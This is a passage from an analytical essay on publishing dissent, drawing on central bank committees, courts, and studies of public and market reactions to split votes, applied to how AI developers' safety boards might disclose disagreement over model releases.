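The first set of paragraphs explained a 5 to 4 vote to hold the rate at 4%. Four of the five members in the majority worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, Bailey, was more convinced by the arguments that inflation would fall, but wanted more than one month of encouraging data. Readers of the November minutes could see that he might soon change sides and which evidence would matter. He voted for a cut in December, and it passed by 5 to 4.

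Members who voted the same way also disagreed with each other. Pill gave more weight to long-term changes in how firms and workers set prices and pay than to the inflation risks in the Bank's published scenario. Lombardelli found the case for weaker spending compelling but argued that the committee could always cut rates later, whereas having to reverse a cut would damage its credibility. In the minority, Taylor rejected the Bank's central forecast outright, while Ramsden gave it some weight.

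Lombardelli's argument is about which mistake would do more harm, while Taylor's is about what is likely to happen. Readers can't see this difference in a vote count, but it affects what could change each member's vote. New evidence might change Taylor's mind, while Lombardelli might vote differently if a cut became easier to reverse, even with the same view of the economy. On a safety board, a short signed paragraph could likewise tell readers whether members disagreed about what is likely to happen or about which mistake would be worse.

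Traders and investors who advise the Bank largely welcomed the changes, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025). But in Central Banking's *BoE's MPC statements not sufficiently 'collective', says Bean*, former deputy governor Charlie Bean complains that the Bank now emphasises individual views "at the expense of the collective". People need to know what the committee as a whole is likely to do, and nine separate opinions may obscure that.

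The objection has some force because a release decision also needs one clear explanation that users and regulators can rely on. But the Bank still publishes a collective summary, and members' individual paragraphs can correct a misleading impression of unity. When the committee raised the rate in November 2026, the only dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted a rise twice as large. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) notes that all nine members supported higher rates but that their statements differed on what should follow.

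### Central banks that withhold names

Other central banks have chosen to publish less. The table includes the Fed for comparison.

| Central bank | Votes | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Names and signed reasons, with the decision | Minutes with the decision, and a transcript of the decision meeting after eight years |
| Federal Reserve | Names, with the decision | Minutes after three weeks, and a full transcript after about five years |
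| European Central Bank | Neither names nor regular counts | Summary without names after about four weeks |
| Reserve Bank of Australia, since 2025 | Count without names, with the decision | Minutes without names after two weeks |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, under its 2019 charter | Count without names, if members fail to reach consensus | Summary without names, with the decision |

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The heads of their national central banks sit on its Governing Council with the six members of its executive board. The ECB's statute makes the council's proceedings confidential but lets it publish the outcome of its deliberations.

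Soon after the ECB opened, Willem Buiter, then an external member of the MPC, argued in *Alice in Euroland* (1999) that unelected officials with so much power should answer to the public as individuals, and that the ECB should publish their votes and its minutes. Otmar Issing, the ECB's first chief economist, replied in *The Eurosystem* (1999) that the council was accountable as a body and that its president already explained decisions promptly at press conferences. He feared that published votes would expose national governors to pressure at home and encourage people to see every decision as a contest between countries.

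Buiter and Issing disagreed mainly about who would use the information. Buiter was thinking of citizens who want to judge whether officials are competent, and Issing of governments that want to know whether their own appointee was loyal. Gersbach and Hahn's model of a shared central bank supports Issing, provided that governments cannot find out the votes privately. If they can, secrecy keeps the votes from the public but does not protect the governors.

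The ECB has become somewhat more open since then. It has published summaries of its monetary policy discussions since 2015, and its president sometimes describes the balance of opinion to reporters. In June 2025, Christine Lagarde said that all but one member had supported a rate cut. This practice lets the president decide when outsiders hear about disagreement, and a developer's chief executive might want the same discretion.

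Australia's central bank publishes how many board members voted each way but not their names, as an independent review recommended in 2023. Its new nine-member board, which began work in March 2025, consists of the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury department and six outsiders. In July 2025 it published its first count, 6 to 3 in favour of leaving the interest rate at 3.85%. Readers could see that three members disagreed, but not whether the head of the Treasury, the government's most senior economic official, was one of them.

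A vote count without names conceals how each member voted only when the vote is split, since a unanimous count reveals everyone's vote. Without names, researchers can still calculate Gerlach-Kristen's skew if they know what the minority wanted, but they cannot compare insiders with outsiders, track how a newcomer votes over time or find out which members tend to be right.

In New Zealand, the governor set interest rates alone until 2019. Under its charter, the committee that took over must seek consensus and vote only if it cannot reach one. In August 2025 it published a 4 to 2 split without names. All six members wanted a cut, but two wanted a larger one. The consensus rule makes each published split more striking, because it shows that discussion failed to settle the matter. It also gives members a reason to give way before a vote, so a run of decisions without dissents would be poor evidence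 that they agreed, unlike a similar run at the MPC.

### What comparisons between countries cannot show

Comparing these central banks' inflation records is a poor way to judge their disclosure rules, because the banks also differ in their economies, their legal goals, who appoints their members and for how long, the size of their committees, and how acceptable it is to oppose the chair. For example, the Fed must pursue both high employment and stable prices, while the ECB puts price stability first.

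A general transparency score may be a poor guide to how open a central bank is about its votes. In the ranking that Warsh used in 2014, only Sweden and New Zealand scored higher than the Bank of England, but New Zealand's governor made decisions alone at the time, so there were no split votes to publish.

Central banks may also choose disclosure rules that suit the committees they already have. A committee that values consensus has little reason to publish votes, while one whose members already argue in public loses little by naming dissenters. If committees that publish votes dissent more, their culture may have produced both the dissents and the disclosure. This is hard to test because outsiders usually cannot count dissents from before a committee began to publish them. For example, nobody outside the Reserve Bank of Australia can say whether its 6 to 3 split in July 2025 would have been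 unusual for its old board.

Studying changes within a single committee avoids some of these problems, but the effect of the Bank of England's signed paragraphs is still hard to assess. The MPC had already split 5 to 4 in August 2025, three months before the paragraphs began, and the energy shock of 2026 soon gave its members new things to disagree about.

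## Dissenting opinions in courts

Judges have signed public dissents for far longer than central bankers have, and courts differ widely in what they allow. Like members of a safety board, judges rule on individual cases, and usually nobody can check afterwards whether they were right. Court records, unlike central bank records, show how often a dissent leads a higher body to review the decision and whether people are less likely to obey a ruling that divided the judges.

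### Four ways to handle disagreement

In the early years of the US Supreme Court, each justice often gave a separate opinion, as English judges did. John Marshall, the chief justice from 1801 to 1835, replaced this practice with a single opinion of the court and discouraged dissent, which he thought would damage the court's legitimacy. Dissents stayed fairly uncommon until about 1940 and then became normal. Epstein, Landes and Posner's *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* counts at least one dissent in 62% of the cases from 1952 to 2008. The justices sign their opinions, so readers learn how each justice voted and why. In about 40% of cases, at least one justice wrote a concurring opinion, which accepts the result but usually adds to the majority's reasoning or disputes it.

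Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court could not publish signed dissents until a reform in December 1970. The same law set a twelve-year term for all the court's judges and ruled out re-election.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints by individuals against European states. It has one judge from each member state, and the judge from the accused state always sits on the case. That judge sits with six colleagues in an ordinary chamber or sixteen in the Grand Chamber. Any judge may attach a signed separate opinion to the judgment. Judges served renewable six-year terms until 2010, when the member states replaced them with a single nine-year term.

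The European Union's Court of Justice publishes no dissents and keeps secret even the number of judges who supported a ruling. According to Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's original statute, the Dutch delegation proposed allowing dissents and the other governments refused. As partial compensation, France proposed a new official, the advocate general, who studies a case and publishes a signed, nonbinding opinion before the judges rule. Outsiders can therefore compare the ruling with an independent view.

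### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, who study international courts, argued in 2017 that a court can fully achieve at most two of three aims: independent judges, accountable judges and visible individual votes. They call this the *judicial trilemma*. By accountability they mainly mean that governments decide whether to reappoint a judge. If a government can see how a judge voted and can refuse to reappoint them, it can punish an unwelcome vote. Either hiding the votes or abolishing reappointment protects the judge.

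| Court | Can judges be reappointed? | Are their votes visible? | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Yes, after six years | No | Visible votes |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | No | Yes | Reappointment |
| German Constitutional Court | No | Yes | Reappointment |
| US Supreme Court | No, they serve for life | Yes | Reappointment |
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Some independence |

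This is a narrow sense of accountability. A judge who serves one long term still has to defend published opinions before lawyers, journalists and other judges, and many people would call that accountability too. For the last row, Dunoff and Pollack claim only that renewable terms and visible votes together create a continuing threat to independence, which judges may resist.

In *The Road Not Taken*, Dunoff and Pollack (2022) compare the two European courts and the International Court of Justice, and find that the effect of dissents on independence depends on how long judges serve and whether they can serve again. This supports their earlier argument. But the comparison is hardly an independent test, since they also devised the theory, and it covers only three courts.

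At the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, an accused state with no judge of its own nationality on the case may appoint a temporary one. In one set of 138 judgments, states did so about 45% of the time, yet these temporary judges wrote the dissents in eight of the ten cases in which a judge opposed an order against the state. They may have been loyal to the government that chose them, or the government may have chosen people who already agreed with it. Either way, their dissents deserve less weight than those of judges with no tie to the accused state.

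Secret votes do not always protect a judge who is up for reappointment. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, because it objected to rulings by three-member panels on which he had sat. Appellate Body members never sign dissents, but on a panel that small, a government can hold each member responsible for the result without knowing who wrote what. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also serve renewable terms, so secret votes may not protect them either.

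A long term protects dissenters only where the people in power respect it. According to the trilemma, life tenure should remove the danger entirely, but Guim (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, questions this. Politicians may not bother to attack a judge who will leave soon, but removing one who would otherwise stay for life may benefit them more than it hurts them politically. In December 2004, Ecuador's Congress dismissed the country's whole Supreme Court, whose judges had no fixed terms.

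The trilemma leaves out pressure from colleagues. Judges on the US federal courts of appeals have life tenure and sign their opinions, as Supreme Court justices do, but they rarely dissent.

### Why judges with life tenure suppress dissent

The courts of appeals stand between the trial courts and the Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Epstein and colleagues find dissents in only 2.6% of these courts' cases, or about 8% of those with a published opinion. The 8% figure is the better comparison with the Supreme Court's 62%, because judges usually publish opinions in their harder cases.

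Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who disagrees. If each of n judges independently has a probability p of favouring the same side, then

chance that the judges disagree = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each judge independently has a 70% chance of voting for a given side, three judges will disagree 63% of the time and nine judges 96% of the time. When Epstein and colleagues allow for judges of different parties, they find that a court of nine is about twice as likely to have a dissent as a panel of three. Actual dissent rates differ by a factor of seven or more.

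They attribute the rest mainly to *dissent aversion*, a judge's reluctance to dissent despite disagreeing with the majority. A dissenter has to write an extra opinion. The majority then has to answer it, and may resent both the work and the criticism. In their random sample of 1,025 published opinions, the majority's opinion averaged 4,733 words when someone dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. The gap was still about 1,380 words after they controlled for factors such as the judges' workload and whether the panel had overturned the lower court.

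The Supreme Court also chooses its cases and tends to pick contentious ones, so dissent aversion may explain less of the gap than Epstein and colleagues suggest. In their data, appeals courts heard seven cases with a much larger bench than usual, and three of those had a dissent. That rate is closer to the Supreme Court's, but seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Comparisons among the regional appeals courts support the theory better. From 1990 to 2006, a court with 10% more cases per judge had about 7% fewer dissents, which makes sense if busy judges have less time to write them. A court with 10% more judges had about 6.5% more dissents. On a large court, any two judges sit together less often, so each has less to lose by annoying the other. After one large court was divided in the early 1980s, the dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but Epstein and colleagues concluded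 that a rising caseload had caused the fall, rather than the court's smaller size.

By this reasoning, it is hard to dissent on a safety board because the board is small, its members work with the same people for years, and they may have to judge several models under deadline pressure. A developer could make dissent easier by giving members paid time and staff to write separate opinions.

Epstein and colleagues use a hypothetical court to show how much disagreement can go unrecorded when judges are reluctant to dissent. The court has five Republican appointees and seven Democratic ones. On a mixed panel of three, the judge whose party is outnumbered disagrees with the other two in 40% of cases, but dissents in only a quarter of those. In every 100 cases, the judges would disagree in about 32 and record a dissent in only 8. That dissent rate matches the real one for published opinions, although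 other combinations of disagreement and reluctance would match it too.

Reluctance to dissent can also distort an individual judge's record. In another of their examples, a Democratic appointee would vote for the conservative side in 30% of cases if judging alone. On a court with ten Republican appointees and one other Democrat, the same judge, equally reluctant to dissent, would vote for the conservative side about 55% of the time. An outsider reading the signed votes would take the judge for a moderate. An outside expert on a safety board full of employees could likewise seem much less worried about a model than he or she was.

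Supreme Court justices also sometimes change sides between their private vote, soon after hearing a case, and the published ruling. A study of 1969 to 1985, which Epstein and colleagues cite, found that at least one justice switched in 37% of cases. When Justice Byron White began in the minority, he moved to the majority 22.5% of the time, but he moved the other way only 3.3% of the time. The majority's draft may have persuaded him, or he may have decided that a dissent was not worth the trouble. The final vote looks the same in both cases, but a record of the first vote would at least show outsiders that he had begun with doubts.

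A judge who enjoys expressing their views, or who has few allies on the court, may dissent often despite the drawbacks. The number of dissents therefore depends partly on judges' temperament.

### Dissent as an alarm to a higher body

A judge can sometimes influence the majority by threatening to dissent. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller argued in 1998 that a judge whose two colleagues belong to the other party can act as a "whistleblower". They use the word more loosely than AI developers do, to mean a member of the panel who can show in a public opinion that the majority twisted the facts or ignored precedent. A majority that expects such an opinion has a reason to compromise or to follow the law more closely.

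If the threat of a dissent works, nobody publishes one. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the dissents judges do publish are usually mistakes, in the sense that the dissenter could not show that the majority was wrong and merely disagreed on a debatable point. By the same logic, a safety board might publish few dissents because its members concede valid objections in private or because they are afraid to object, and the number of dissents alone would not show which.

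When the threat fails, a dissent may still attract the attention of the Supreme Court, which agrees to hear only a small fraction of the cases that losing parties bring to it. Epstein and colleagues compared 650 requests that the court accepted between 1986 and 1993 with a random sample of 705 that it refused. After weighting the two groups to match their real proportions, they estimated the chance of a hearing:

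| Ruling by the appeals court | Chance that the Supreme Court hears the case |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1.7% |
| With a dissent | 9.0% |

The dissents may not have caused the difference, because difficult and important cases attract both dissents and Supreme Court review, and this comparison does not control for that. Epstein and colleagues note that other studies that did control for such factors reached consistent results. Even so, the Supreme Court declined to hear roughly nine in ten of the cases with a dissent.

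This kind of alarm is also most informative when it is rare, according to a 2014 formal model by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec. Beyond a certain point, the higher court learns so little from each alarm that further alarms make the lower court less likely to comply.

A dissent can alert a higher body without being published. OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's LTBT could both receive dissents privately. They have far fewer decisions to review than the Supreme Court, so they could examine every split vote instead of one in eleven. But they would need the power to act on what they found. A majority has much less reason to compromise with a dissenter when an overseer can only ask questions than when it can overturn the ruling, as the Supreme Court can.

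### Whether states obey split rulings

The best argument for hiding dissent is that dissent weakens a ruling. Chief Justice Earl Warren worked to make the court unanimous in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in state schools, because he expected fierce resistance. In The Loop's *The Dilemma of Dissent*, the political scientist Daniel Naurin writes that a split vote may make people wonder whether the judges got the law and the facts right. The courts of France, Austria and the EU avoid this by publishing a single judgment without dissents.

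Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen tested the argument on human rights rulings, which states often fail to carry out. They examined 1,272 orders by the Inter-American Court, each requiring a state to take a specific step, such as paying compensation or changing a law. The court later checks whether the state has complied, and it had confirmed full compliance with 55% of the orders. Judges had split on 80 of the 1,272.

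Naurin and Stiansen found that states complied much less often with split orders than with unanimous orders of the same kind. Their model predicts full compliance with 24% of split orders and 56% of unanimous ones. The difference was not significant before they accounted for the kind of order. Most of the split orders concerned money, and states had obeyed 71% of the orders to pay, but only 24% of the orders to change a law and 15% of those that required prosecutions or other action by their courts. Naurin and Stiansen also found a relationship in the same direction at the European Court of Human Rights.

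The evidence for this apparently large effect is fragile. The 80 split orders come from only 11 judgments against six states. States may also have resisted those judgments for reasons unrelated to the vote. One dissent came in a case against Costa Rica about whether life begins at conception, and a unanimous ruling would probably have met resistance there too. Naurin and Stiansen allowed for several signs of earlier resistance, including whether the state had admitted responsibility and whether it had appointed a temporary judge. But they calculated that one more factor, correlated fairly weakly with both dissent and disobedience (0.15 with each), would make the result statistically insignificant.

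Opponents of a ruling do quote dissents. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 against Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners. In a later House of Lords debate, Lord Scott said he found the five dissenters far more convincing than the majority. Italy's Constitutional Court went further in 2015, when it held that Italian judges had to follow only the European court's settled case law and listed strong dissents among the signs that a point was not settled.

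It is less clear that such quotations change the outcome, since British politicians had plenty of other reasons to oppose votes for prisoners. Dunoff and Pollack conclude that dissents have little systematic effect on the legitimacy of international courts. They find that legitimacy suffers more when the pattern of dissents suggests that judges are biased, for instance towards their own countries. They cite three academic articles on the dispute over prisoners' votes, but none discusses the dissenting opinions. Their conclusion is compatible with Naurin and Stiansen's, because a court can keep its general reputation while a government uses one dissent as an excuse. Survey experiments on what ordinary people think of split rulings by domestic courts have also produced mixed results.

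Critics of the trilemma have extended it to include this concern. Gleider Hernández would add the court's collective authority as a fourth value, according to *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (de Búrca, 2017). Charlie Bean made a similar complaint about the Bank of England's signed paragraphs.

How much authority an AI developer's safety board risks by publishing a split vote depends on who has to obey the decision. If the board votes 4 to 3 to block a profitable release, executives who want to go ahead can quote the three dissenters, as Lord Scott quoted the five judges. This is less of a risk for a board whose decisions bind the company than for one that only gives advice. If the board votes 4 to 3 to approve the release, nobody has to be persuaded to comply, and the lost authority may be a benefit because users and regulators would know to be more careful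 with the model.

### How often dissenters turn out to be right

Defenders of dissent often say it corrects the law over time. The most famous example is Justice John Marshall Harlan's lone dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case in which the Supreme Court approved racial segregation. The court abandoned that position 58 years later in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Dissenters have also persuaded legislators. In 2007, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from a ruling that made it harder for workers to sue over unequal pay, and Congress changed the law less than two years later.

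People remember these dissents because they were exceptional. Nobody seems to have counted what share of all dissents later became law, but citation counts give a rough idea. Epstein and colleagues examined 266 Supreme Court cases with dissents from the terms that began in 1963, 1980 and 1990. In 213 of those cases (80%), the Supreme Court had never cited any dissent. In cases with a single dissenting opinion, the court had cited the dissent 0.24 times on average and the majority opinion 7.8 times. Appeals courts were even less likely to cite their own dissents. Of 80 dissenting opinions, 72 had no later citation from the court that issued them.

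So at most about a fifth of these Supreme Court cases had a dissent that the court later cited, and the court can cite a dissent without adopting it. Judges can also adopt an argument without naming its source, so the true share of dissents that were later adopted is unknown, though it is probably small. Dunoff and Pollack reach a similar view of international courts. They find that dissents help the law develop, but they see little evidence that dissents later become majority rulings.

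A low rate of adoption does not prove that the dissenters were wrong, because courts generally follow their earlier rulings, including mistaken ones, even when a later judge would have decided differently. Safety boards do not have to follow their earlier decisions and often receive new test results within months, so their dissents might resemble those at the Bank of England, where the minority's position helped to predict the next decision.

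None of this shows whether publishing dissents leads judges to better rulings. Researchers have no agreed set of correct rulings to compare against, so they rely on substitutes such as the length of opinions, citations and review by a higher court. A majority that writes 1,380 more words in reply to a dissenter may have thought harder about the case, or it may only have defended itself at greater length. Comparing the same German court's rulings before and after the 1970 reform would not isolate the effect of dissents, because the reform allowed them and abolished re-election at the same time.

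## How the public and markets react to disclosed disagreement

Publishing dissents might show outsiders how far to trust each decision, which could make it worthwhile even if it never improved the decisions themselves. Judges and executives more often fear that it will make people trust every decision less. Researchers have tested whether this happens with court rulings and interest rate decisions.

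### Trust and justified trust

Trust is *justified* when it matches how reliable a decision is. In the earlier example of five reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, learning that a "safe" majority was only 3 to 2 should lower a reader's confidence from 83.7% to 70%. A poll would record this as a loss of trust of nearly 14 points, but the lower figure would be justified because it matches the reliability of a 3 to 2 decision.

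After a 5 to 0 vote, the reader's confidence should rise to 98.6%. Weighted by how often each vote count occurs, justified confidence averages 83.7%, the same as without disclosure. So among readers who understand the votes, publication lowers trust in close decisions and raises it in clear ones, without reducing trust overall.

A fall in trust after a split vote is not by itself an argument against disclosure. It would be a problem if people lost as much confidence over a lone dissenter as over a near tie, or if they gained none from unanimity. Most experiments are poorly suited to testing this because they ask people whether they accept court rulings, and nobody can say which rulings deserved acceptance.

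### Survey experiments on court rulings

The first studies found little public reaction to split rulings. Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, describes two of them. In 1987 Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls from before and after 18 US Supreme Court decisions and found no effect of unanimity, but only two of the 18 were unanimous. In 2005 James Gibson and two colleagues had people read about a fictional case over Florida's ballots from the 2000 presidential election. Being told that the judges had split along party lines made little difference to people's willingness to accept the ruling.

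Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009), in *Courting the Public*, found more support for the judges' fears. They wrote mock newspaper reports of Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, in which the justices were either unanimous or split by the narrowest margin. Unanimous rulings won more support on all three issues. Later accounts disagree about who was persuaded. According to Bentsen, unanimity helped even among people who disliked the ruling, but Salamone (2011), in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, says the gain was limited to people who already agreed with the ruling.

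Salamone also points out that all the participants were political science students at one Californian university. The reports varied both the court's vote and whether it had followed precedent, so readers may have reacted to the combination. The experiment included no 8 to 1 rulings, and a lone dissent might affect readers quite differently from a 5 to 4 split.

In Salamone's experiment, 600 people from across the United States gave their opinions on several issues, then read one-sentence reports of invented Supreme Court rulings. Some reports gave the vote as unanimous, 8 to 1 or 5 to 4, and others did not mention the vote. Respondents who disagreed with a ruling then said whether they accepted it as the final word or wanted someone to challenge it.

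The vote made no reliable difference to people who already favoured the ruling. For people who had opposed it, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share who accepted the ruling, compared with opponents who read nothing about the vote. Each cell gives the raw change first, then the change after Salamone reweighted the groups to make them more alike in politics, age and other traits. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

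| Subject of the ruling | 9 to 0 | 8 to 1 | 5 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | +2, +1 | −3, +4 | +3, +1 |
| Employers reading staff messages | +9, +6 | +14, +30* | +14, +30* |
| Settling contract disputes | +17*, +22* | +18*, +26* | +9, +16 |

People felt most strongly about same-sex unions, and how the judges voted did not affect their response. On staff messages, about which roughly half held strong views, any dissent seemed to make opponents more willing to accept defeat. On contract disputes, which few people cared about, a large majority on the court seemed to persuade people. In *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, Salamone (2014) interprets the result on staff messages as a matter of fairness, since losers who see that a judge took their side may conclude that the court gave them a proper hearing.

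The groups were too small to provide strong evidence, with between 57 and 80 opponents in each. With 60 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 25 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The result for staff messages also depends on the reweighting, which raised the estimate from 14 points to 30.

Bentsen ran a larger test in Norway, whose Supreme Court has published individual opinions since 1863 and splits in about one in five cases. In late 2016, Bentsen asked 1,085 people from a nationally representative panel to imagine rulings on three subjects, including whether children could stay in the country if the state deported their parents. Some read that the court had decided unanimously, some read that it had split three to two, and some read nothing about the vote.

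Disclosing the 3 to 2 split raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by 9% compared with saying nothing about the vote. It made no significant difference to the other two rulings and did no detectable harm in any of the three cases. Supporters and opponents of the ruling reacted in much the same way, unlike in Salamone's experiment.

This is good evidence against the fear that any dissent turns people against a court, but weaker evidence that dissent is better than unanimity. The unanimous version also raised acceptance of the asylum ruling, by 5%, though chance could explain that gain. The gap between the two versions is only about one standard error. People may have liked knowing how the judges voted. Fairness is a plausible explanation, but neither Bentsen nor Salamone asked respondents whether the procedure seemed fair.

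Whether people liked the result mattered much more than any effect the vote had. Among Norwegians who read nothing about the vote, acceptance of the asylum ruling was 53% lower for opponents than for supporters.

A safety board should be careful about taking comfort from these results. People could reasonably accept a 3 to 2 decision more readily than one with no reported vote if the dissent convinces them that members are free to object. But a close vote is not a good reason to think the model is safer. A developer could even gain goodwill from token dissents that never changed a decision.

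### What changes outside the survey

Survey respondents read about a split in a neutral sentence, but most of the public would hear about one from journalists. Salamone examined editorials in newspapers across the country about Supreme Court rulings from the terms that began in 1994 through 2004. Other things being equal, the expected number of editorials was 2.15 for a 5 to 4 ruling and 1.22 for an 8 to 1 ruling. Nearly all the difference came from criticism, as an 8 to 1 ruling drew about as many friendly editorials as a 5 to 4 ruling but roughly a fifth as many hostile ones.

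One example is *Kelo v. City of New London*, a 2005 case about whether a city could take private homes for commercial development. Most legal scholars had expected the city to win, and the national press had shown little interest. After the court ruled 5 to 4 for the city, 15 of 23 newspapers in one database ran editorials on it, and 13 of those were critical. The ruling was unpopular, so the close vote can explain only part of the reaction. Still, a safety board that published its votes would probably get most of its attention when it was divided, and people who follow the news would overestimate how often that happened.

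People's reaction to a split vote may also depend on why they think the board split. *Beyond the Myth of Legality*, by Magalhães, Skiple and colleagues, reports experiments in Norway and Portugal in which people thought courts less fair when the judges were described to them as partisan. A safety board could face the same reaction if reporters described a 4 to 3 vote as the sales side beating the safety side. Publishing the members' reasons would give readers another explanation, though the reasons might also confirm the reporters' account.

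An institution's reputation probably affects the reaction too. Salamone repeated the American experiment with rulings from federal appeals courts and found that division had no effect. Few people know much about those courts, and fewer still could name a member of an AI developer's safety board. Perhaps the safest prediction is that most of the public won't react to such a board's disagreements, and that the audience will be journalists, investors, regulators and business customers.

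### Households and a divided central bank

Unlike courts, which settle disputes, central banks and safety boards judge what is likely to happen. For them, what people come to expect matters more than whether people accept a decision. In *Household Expectations and Dissent Among Policymakers*, Grebe and Tillmann (2022) studied such expectations among 2,927 participants in a German central bank survey in July 2021. Participants imagined that the ECB had left its interest rate at 0%, with inflation at 1% and a target of 2%. They then gave the lowest and highest inflation they expected over the next one to two years.

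Participants then either learned nothing more or learned that the bank's president had told the media one of three things: that the decision was unanimous, that there were dissenting votes, or that it was unanimous "despite different opinions". Each participant then divided 100 points among ten ranges of possible inflation. Grebe and Tillmann measured uncertainty mainly by the width of the middle half of each person's forecast.

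They conclude that dissent made households less certain about inflation, but their figures support a more limited claim. By their main measure, news of unanimity also widened forecasts, and the two effects did not differ significantly in the basic analysis. The difference became significant only when they let the effect vary with age or education, and in the analysis by age, the widening was concentrated among people aged 45 and over.

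The effect also depended on how sure people were at first. By the basic estimates, news of dissent widened the forecast range of people whose lowest and highest guesses had been less than about 1.8 percentage points apart. It narrowed the range of people who had started with a wider one, compared with similar people who heard nothing about the vote. News of unanimity had a similar but weaker effect. Hearing about the vote at all seems to have made people reconsider their first answer.

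Even where dissent did increase uncertainty, the effect wasn't necessarily harmful. Grebe and Tillmann point to research showing that people who are less certain about inflation are less willing to buy expensive goods, which a central bank may want to avoid. But euro area inflation passed 8% in 2022, so a household that had allowed for a wide range of outcomes was better prepared than one that had trusted the inflation target. Similarly, when a safety board is unsure about a model, the developer's customers should share that uncertainty.

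The households did not learn what the dissenters wanted. Grebe and Tillmann suggest that many assumed the dissenters wanted a higher rate, because it was already at zero. They conclude that reporting dissent without saying what the dissenters wanted makes it harder to guide people's expectations. They also think the ECB should stop letting its president decide whether to mention a split. Both points favour a fixed rule of publishing the number of dissents and at least the direction of each.

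### Stock prices after dissents

Investors have more reason than households to study a vote, and their reactions are easier to time. In *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets*, Madeira and Madeira (2019) used a change in when the Fed publishes its votes. Until early 2002, the Fed announced its interest rate decisions promptly but published the votes weeks later, in the minutes. Since March 2002, it has named the dissenters in the announcement. Madeira and Madeira tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, from ten minutes before each announcement to twenty minutes after.

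From March 2002 to January 2018, the index fell around the time of 62.7% of the announcements that reported a dissent and 38.9% of the unanimous ones. On average, it lost value after dissents and gained value after unanimous votes. Before 2002, when investors could not see the vote, there was no such gap. The committee was often divided in that period too, at 22 of 70 meetings, so if the economic troubles that divide it were enough to push shares down, they should have done so then as well.

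Other changes after 2002 could still have contributed, since this is a comparison of two periods. Madeira and Madeira checked several and found that the gap existed before the financial crisis and remained after they allowed for surprise rate changes, repeated dissents and the direction of the dissent. Statements that reported dissents were not longer than unanimous statements from the same years, nor did they differ more from the statement before them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Dissent in FOMC Meeting and the Announcement Drift*, Madeira attributes the falls to investors becoming more pessimistic.

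Madeira and Madeira found that share prices fell after dissents and rose after unanimous votes. They take the falls as a sign that more openness may not always be beneficial, but this overlooks the rises. If division is bad news, investors who can see the votes should react in roughly this way. Without the votes, they had to treat both kinds of decision alike. The study can't show whether the price changes were the right size.

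The falls in share prices could still affect how members vote. Madeira and Madeira suggest that policymakers may be reluctant to dissent because they know markets will react. The pressure could be much stronger at an AI developer with publicly traded shares. A Fed dissent moves the whole market slightly, but a dissent over a flagship model could lower one company's share price, and the dissenter and most of their colleagues may own shares in that company.

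Delay would weaken this pressure. Before 2002, the Fed usually published its minutes a few days after the following meeting, and Madeira and Madeira found that share prices did not react significantly to the votes in them. By then, investors had a newer decision to think about. A safety board might also avoid a market reaction if it published its votes after the developer had released its next model, but customers would have used the first model without knowing that the board had been divided over it.

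### Uncertain numbers and divided experts

A board can admit doubt without reporting a disagreement. It might write that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 2 to 10 percentage points. That range expresses *technical uncertainty*, the margin of error in a measurement or estimate. *Expert disagreement* occurs when qualified people reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

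Disagreement among experts may reduce trust more than a margin of error does. A single source that gives a range seems to know the limits of its knowledge, whereas a dispute can make all the experts look less competent, as in Visser and Swank's model of committees. Disagreement can also lead readers to suspect that employers or shareholdings influenced the experts' views, and it lets readers side with whichever expert they already preferred.

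The court experiments may not show this harm, because people may expect judges to argue about values but scientists to agree about facts. A safety board's decisions involve both values and facts. Readers might think it normal for a board to split over whether a release is worth the risk, but see a split over what a biology test showed as a sign of incompetence.

When the dispute is about a quantity, a board could report a range of estimates instead of a vote. Each member would privately estimate, for example, the chance that the model gives novices meaningful help. The board would publish the median and the range, such as 10%, with estimates from 3% to 40%. Readers would learn more from this than from a vote count of 5 to 2, because they could see how far apart the members were. If the members agreed on the chance but disagreed about how much risk to accept, a range would be misleading, and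 the honest disclosure would be a vote with reasons.

### Disclosure compared with a leak

All these court and household experiments compare a reported split with a unanimous vote or with silence. But a board that says nothing also risks the split coming out anyway, as reporters have already revealed disputes inside AI companies. People may then resent the board for hiding the disagreement, even if they forgive the disagreement itself.

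A board that cared only about its own reputation would do better to hide a split if

chance of a leak < (trust if the secret holds − trust after disclosure) / (trust if the secret holds − trust after a leak)

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people would trust the board if it kept the split secret, 56% if it disclosed the split and 40% if the split leaked. Secrecy would then produce more trust on average only if the chance of a leak were below 4/20, or 20%. The experiments so far have not measured trust after a leak. The risk also grows with each split the board hides. If each has a 5% chance of leaking, a board that hides ten has about a 40% chance of at least one leak, which would make people doubt its silence about the others.

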